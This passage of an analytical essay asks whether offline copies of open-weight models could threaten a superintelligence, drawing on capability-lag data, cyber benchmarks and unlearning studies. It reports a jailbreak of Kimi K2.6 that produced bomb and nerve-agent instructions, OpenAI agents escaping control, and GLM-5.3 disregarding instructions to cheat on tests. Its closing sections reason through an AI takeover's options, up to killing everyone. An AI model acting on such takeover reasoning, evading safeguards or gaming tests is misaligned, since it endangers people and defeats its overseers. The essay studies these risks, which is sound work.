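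Nesov therefore thinks policymakers should judge a release by its pretraining. He suggests two measures, training computation and perplexity. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about text it hasn't seen. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests leaves most of what it learned about predicting text intact.

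If Nesov is right, an unchanged stored copy could become more valuable over time, which supports the fourth premise. His measures have practical problems, though. Models divide text into tokens differently, so researchers have to convert perplexity to a per-character figure before comparing models. Training computation can also be misleading because methods improve, as they did between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash.

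The argument also depends on better methods reaching the person with the file. People could use R1 and the Stanford examples to improve Llama 3.1 because they had internet access. If the laboratories closed and a group had only what was on its own disks, it would have to invent the next method itself. A group that comes out of hiding after ten years and finds the research papers published in that time could get much more from its old file than one that works alone throughout.

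### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

The main dispute about how far further training can raise a model began in April 2025, when Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained versions did better with one attempt, as expected, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

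Yue and colleagues found that nearly every problem a model could solve after reinforcement learning was one its base model also sometimes solved. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then used it, made models find good solutions more reliably but gave them no new ways of reasoning. It also seemed to narrow the range of approaches they tried. Training on a stronger model's answers did extend what a model could solve. An isolated group can use reinforcement learning but has no stronger model, so these findings suggest it would struggle to extend what its old model can solve.

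One reply is that the base models got some of their answers by luck. The 2024 and 2025 AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can reach the right one through faulty reasoning, especially in hundreds of attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models on AIME problems even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base models' reasoning on hard problems by hand and found correct solutions, so luck can't explain their whole result.

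Another reply is that the training was too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The original model failed some puzzles no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved them almost every time. The model improved most where it had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that it already handled well, the extra training made little difference or reduced the number it could solve when given many attempts.

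The study's starting model had already been trained on R1's answers, so even this result came partly from a stronger model. The starting model is also far smaller than K3, and a small model may have more to learn from a logic puzzle than a large one. The study still makes a hard limit on improvement unlikely, at least for skills that a computer can check step by step.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has the ability by Yue and colleagues' measure. The successful attempt is easy to pick out when a mathematics question has a known answer, but nobody can make 500 attempts at a month-long research project and see which one works. Reinforcement learning that raises the success rate from one in 500 to one in two would therefore matter a great deal to someone rebuilding AI, whether or not the model already had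 the ability.

But by the same measure, the progress may not last, because reinforcement learning takes more compute as the successes it depends on become rarer. K3 and the other recent open models have already been through a lot of it, so the easy improvements are probably gone. A base model that hasn't had this training has more room to improve than a finished reasoning model, but may only catch up with it.

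### Knowledge that the model never had

Attempts to keep knowledge out of models provide the clearest evidence on adding it. Developers have tried to make finished models "unlearn" dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A hundred examples can't teach a whole subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

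Removing the subject from the pretraining text works better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. The models trained on filtered text knew much less about that subject and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

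O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it far better than models protected by other methods. Three hundred million tokens is a lot for fine-tuning, but only about one two-thousandth of the 550 billion used in pretraining. The experiment suggests that a group with a stored copy could find it slow and expensive to train a new field of science into the weights, even with suitable text.

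The result may not apply to every model. Casper and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues found one kind of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering also seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as abusive language. Larger models may learn more from fewer documents, so a few that slip past the filter could be enough to teach them what it was meant to remove.

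A much cheaper way to supply missing knowledge is to put it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues did this, the filtered models could use the information. A stored model could likewise read a textbook that wasn't in its training data. K3 can process a million tokens at once, about 750,000 words or several long textbooks, with little extra memory. With a search program and a disk of books, the model could look up far more than it could hold at once.

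An old model given a library would have to reread the material each time, and reading about a subject doesn't replace long practice in it, for a model or a person. But someone preparing an offline copy can easily add a library, whereas pretraining on new text would take chips the group rebuilding AI may never have. The library could cover everything people had published about training AI by the time the copy went offline. If building a much better model needs something that hadn't been discovered by then, the group would have to find it through its own experiments.

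## Whether an offline open model could threaten a superintelligence

The fifth premise is that something people build from a stored copy could threaten a superintelligence. A threat can mean three things, each much harder to achieve than the last.

1. The model helps people do serious damage, for example by breaking into computer networks.
2. The model helps people do AI research, including research on its own successor.
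3. The model, or something people build from it, competes with a superintelligence for control of computers, factories or territory.

Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next. In September 2026, for example, the security company Mindgard got Kimi K2.6 to ignore its safety training, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Over a week, the model produced instructions for making bombs and nerve agents, then wrote the instructions for a second assistant with even fewer restrictions. A Mindgard researcher said such an agent could in theory start a swarm of self-improving ones. But the behavior Mindgard observed belongs to the first level, because giving an assistant new instructions changes none of its weights and doesn't make it any better at research.

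### How far open models trail closed ones

No superintelligence exists to measure open models against, but many researchers have compared them with the best closed models. They usually express the difference as a lag, meaning how long ago a closed model first reached the score an open model has now.

Epoch AI found that the best open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The open model Kimi K2.6 came out in April and scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier. GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2.

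The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to close. A four-month lag therefore doesn't mean that open developers could reach today's best closed models in four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes the same distinction using another index. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already 9 points ahead of both.

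Governments run their own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI (2026)) and GLM-5.2. Tabbit (2026) summarises the GLM-5.2 results. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers computer security. For GLM-5.3, The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports NIST's estimate, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of security skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of visual reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

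| Source, 2026 | Open models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | The best since January | General | 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Computer security | 4 to 7 |
| Tabbit, on CAISI's July results | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, September | Several | Visual reasoning | About 7 |
| The Straits Times, on NIST's estimate | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | About 4 |
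| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6 to 7 |

Open models' lag in computer security has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured for those released during most of 2025. UK AISI warns that its results don't support conclusions about other abilities.

The shorter estimates of the gap may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests, which developers can train for, with results on private ones, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch AI's estimate from four months to nearly eight. But the private results may underrate open models, because testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may not set them up well. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for the gap in late 2026.

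The lag applies to a new open model on the day it comes out. If closed models keep improving, a copy that was six months behind when its owner unplugged the disk will be two and a half years behind two years later. Some open developers have allegedly kept up by training on the answers of closed models, which the owner of an offline copy can no longer do.

### Helping people do damage

Testers have examined the newest open models most closely in computer security. UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models completed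 it in six and seven of ten.

The institutes also gave K3 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked it to turn each into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent on this test, ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models scored 76.2 per cent. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws.

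GLM-5.3 came out the next month and did better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company claimed a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3's claimed score is more than double the institutes' score for GLM-5.2. The large jump is probably real, because Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

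Open models are weaker at long operations than at short ones. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 was the first open model to complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. K3 made progress on a harder set, which requires finding new flaws in real software, but completed none of it. GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

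None of these simulations includes a defender who notices the attack and responds. An attacker also needs more than a model. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can supply much of the skill and knowledge but very little of the rest. In other fields, models' knowledge is also incomplete. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (CAISSI is CAISI's new name) describes a test of 600 questions about chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. About 30 leading models typically got half of them right, and the best got 67 per cent.

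Open models can evidently help people harm other people, but harming a superintelligence is a different task. A pathogen, the danger that worries many governments most, would not harm a machine. An AI better at security than all of these models could find and fix flaws in its own systems before anyone with K3 found them, though it might miss some. Zhang points out that a defender has to guard against every flaw because an attacker needs only one, and that early polling of experts suggests attackers may have the advantage for now.

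Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, against OpenAI agents that had got out of control. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), simple accounts of Sino-American rivalry leave out cases like this. The older, freely available model was useful against a leading laboratory's agents, but Hugging Face also had working servers, skilled staff and OpenAI's eventual cooperation, and the agents weren't trying to take over the world.

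### Helping people do AI research

The most relevant evidence for the second level is *PostTrainBench*, where GLM-5.2 with a specialised scaffold did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol with an ordinary one. Open models have at times been much further behind on WeirdML, which tests how well models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. DeepSeek-R1 arrived only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model but did not quite match it.

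In both tests someone else chooses the problem and a program scores the answer, whereas researchers have to choose their own problems and work out whether a result means anything. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents can do this, using two questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

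Two failures are too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The pattern does match what Lim and colleagues saw on *PostTrainBench*, where agents corrected details but rarely changed strategy. Since open models trail closed ones by several months, K3 probably couldn't have done this research alone either, but it could still have done a lot of programming for people who knew what to try.

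How much that would speed up a project depends on what else takes time. If *c* is the share of a project spent on work that the model makes *k* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c* ÷ *k*)

An offline group would get less out of an AI assistant than a well-equipped laboratory would, because a group with very few chips spends most of its time waiting for experiments to finish. If programming takes 60 per cent of a project's time, an assistant that makes programming ten times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 2.2. If programming takes only 20 per cent of the time, the factor is 1.2.

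A group that tested its model on old problems could also badly overestimate how well it would do on new ones. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway. This produced correct answers to problems that somebody had already solved.

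### Competing with a superintelligence

Nobody can test the third level, so people can only argue about it. One argument for the threat is that if open models are only six months behind when the first superintelligence appears, an open model might match it six months later.

How much a six-month lead is worth depends on how fast the leader improves. Suppose that the leader's ability to do useful work doubles at regular intervals and that the follower takes the same path later. Then:

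leader's advantage = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If the follower is six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable, so the follower could be a serious competitor. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 67 million times. The argument therefore works if AI progress stays near its present pace, but fails if a superintelligence can greatly speed up its own development. The lag also grows with every month that a copy stays offline.

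People can also try many times. If 50 groups each have a 1 per cent chance of success in any year, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is more than 99 per cent (1 − 0.99^500). But this assumes that groups fail through bad luck, which another attempt can overcome. They may instead all fail because they lack computing power. If there is a 90 per cent chance that no group of that size could ever succeed, the overall chance is at most 10 per cent, however many groups try.

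Third, a weaker rival can still do serious damage. A country with a handful of nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one because it could destroy a few cities. A weaker AI might similarly be able to wreck a chip factory or expose the stronger one's plans. This requires attack to take fewer resources than defence, even against a more capable defender. That is most likely early on, while the superintelligence depends on a few large sites that it can't quickly replace.

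The main counterargument is that an offline group has few chips. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours to train. It also includes Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's training compute. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily governments could find a site of each size.

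| H100 chips | Time to repeat Grok 4's training | Time at K2.5's cost | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 280 years | 3.3 years | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 28 years | 4 months | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 2.8 years | 12 days | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 3.4 months | 1 day | Easy |

If training a model costs as much as Grok 4 did, a group small enough to hide would be far too slow, and one large enough to make progress would be fairly easy to find. If it costs only as much as K2.5 did, a hidden group could produce a comparable model within a few years. The comparison probably overstates the saving, because Epoch AI marks its figure for Grok 4 as speculative and K2.5 may have benefited from the answers of closed models. Still, the chip shortage would stop a hidden group only if training methods don't become much cheaper, though a model that scores like K2.5 is nowhere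 near a superintelligence.

The incumbent would be improving all this time. If it controls a million chips, it can do in one hour what a group with 100 chips does in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. It would stop pulling ahead only if it hit a limit that more computing power can't overcome. The group might then slowly close the gap, provided it could get past the same problems with much less hardware.

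The incumbent could also watch for large-scale computing. Epoch AI assumes 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 10,000 chips would draw about 13 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat that the site has to remove. A hundred chips draw about as much power as a supermarket and would be harder to notice. This assumes the incumbent can monitor power networks and equipment deliveries around the world, which a new superintelligence might not yet be able to do.

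Timing weakens the argument that stored copies could threaten a superintelligence. Building a rival is most feasible just after the first superintelligence appears, when its lead is small and its control is incomplete. But at that point AI companies still have their own models and thousands of chips, so hardly anyone needs a stored copy. Stored copies become essential only after those companies are gone, and by then the superintelligence has probably pulled far ahead.

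### What an AI could do about copies it cannot destroy

An incumbent superintelligence might still want to deal with a small risk. Building a rival from a stored copy requires the copy, suitable computers with power, and people with enough skill and freedom to do the work. Removing any one of these prevents the rebuilding, so an incumbent that can't destroy every copy can still act against the computers or the people.

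| Option | What it achieves | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting copies | Makes people repeat the pretraining | A very long search that can never be known to be complete |
| Denying chips and power | Stops large-scale use of any model, old or new | Small clusters remain, and people may resist |
| Monitoring people | Catches attempts early, whatever method they use | It has to continue for as long as people exist |
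| Bargaining | Gets people's help and reduces their reasons to build a rival | Each side has to be able to trust or check the other |
| Killing everyone | Ends all human attempts for good | The attempt could fail, and the AI loses human labour |

Hunting down copies achieves the least for the effort. The earlier calculation showed that a destroyer needs a near-perfect success rate against every disk to have even odds of eliminating a popular model. Even then, people would still know how to train models. A group with its own training text and 512 H800 chips, the kind DeepSeek used, could replace a lost DeepSeek-V3 in about seven and a half months. A group with no chips couldn't use a copy anyway. Destroying copies therefore mainly hinders groups in between, such as one with 16 chips, for which a copy saves years.

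Chips are a better target because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and all of them depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. An AI that took over those factories would gain chips while cutting off everyone else. Chips also wear out in use. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted Meta's work about 220 times, equivalent to an annual fault rate of about 9 per cent. Some of those chips may have been repairable, but a hidden cluster would need spare parts that nobody was making any more, while a stored disk needs no parts until it is used.

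Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would likewise have governments control chips and leave existing copies alone. An AI might be more willing than governments to destroy chips or cut off electricity, because it would not care what people lost.

Monitoring people would cover what chip controls miss, including a group that finds a way to train good models on ordinary computers. If an AI used a constant kilowatt to watch each person, enough to run a good deal of computing, watching 8 billion people would take 8 terawatts, or about 40 per cent of humanity's current energy use. That would be a very large demand for an AI confined to existing power stations, but about two parts in a hundred trillion of the supply for an AI that could one day collect the Sun's whole output.

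Bargaining would be most attractive while the AI still needed people to run its factories and power stations. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that if the law let AI systems own property and make enforceable contracts, both sides would gain more from trade than from attacking each other. But an agreement to surrender stored copies would be impossible to check, because people could not prove that they had handed over every disk. A limit on large computing clusters would be much easier to check. Once the AI no longer needed anything from people, they could offer little in return for being left alone except a promise not to cause trouble.

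Killing everyone is the only option in the table that rules out every future human attempt, including attempts that start from nothing. It would not stop AI systems that already run without people. An AI that tried it before it had machines to maintain its own hardware would also risk its own survival, since power stations and chip factories need skilled workers and constant repairs.

### Whether the threat is a reason to kill

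Soares's claim that killing people would be the AI's easiest option could be true even if people would probably fail to build a rival. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to accept even a tiny risk from them if removing it took fewer resources than the AI could expect to lose by leaving it.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, questioned part of this in a comment on Soares's post. He thought it reasonably likely that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50 per cent than 99 per cent. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources. If so, even a very slight preference for letting people live could protect them. Soares answers in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that such concern for what other beings want grew out of particular features of human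 history, and that an AI would not acquire it by default.

The threat of a rival could be a much stronger motive than resources. If people left alone have a one-in-a-million chance of building something that takes everything from the AI, its expected loss is a millionth of what it has, which is a thousand times the larger of Christiano's figures. An AI that would give up the resources to spare people might therefore still not accept the danger, which is a point in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares.

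But the AI should compare killing everyone with its other options, which would already have removed most of the danger. Suppose an unwatched humanity has a 1 per cent chance of building a successful rival. Controlling chips reduces this to 0.01 per cent, and monitoring people as well reduces it to 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million. Killing everyone after that can reduce the AI's risk from a rival by at most one in a million. If the attempt has a 1-in-100,000 chance of ending in the AI's own destruction, it adds at least ten times as much risk as it removes. Killing everyone is still the better choice for the AI if the attempt carries no risk and the AI places no value on people.

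These numbers are only illustrative, but they show where the two sides differ. Yudkowsky and Soares can be right if a superintelligence could kill everyone with almost no risk, if its other options left a danger it could easily remove, and if it had no concern for people at all. The motive to kill would also change over time. An early superintelligence might need human workers, and a much later one might be so far ahead that the remaining danger was close to zero. The motive would be strongest in between, once the AI could manage without people but before it was safe from them.

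Stored copies affect this comparison only by letting people build a rival sooner. If every copy vanished, people could still train a new model given enough chips and time, so MIRI's argument would still apply, with slightly smaller numbers. Surviving copies that nobody has the computers to improve are less dangerous than plenty of chips and no copies. An AI that knew it could never find the last copy would have good reason to stop looking and focus on data centres, chip factories and the people able to use them. Whether it then controlled, paid or killed those people would depend on the risks and drawbacks of each option, and hardly at all on the stored copies.
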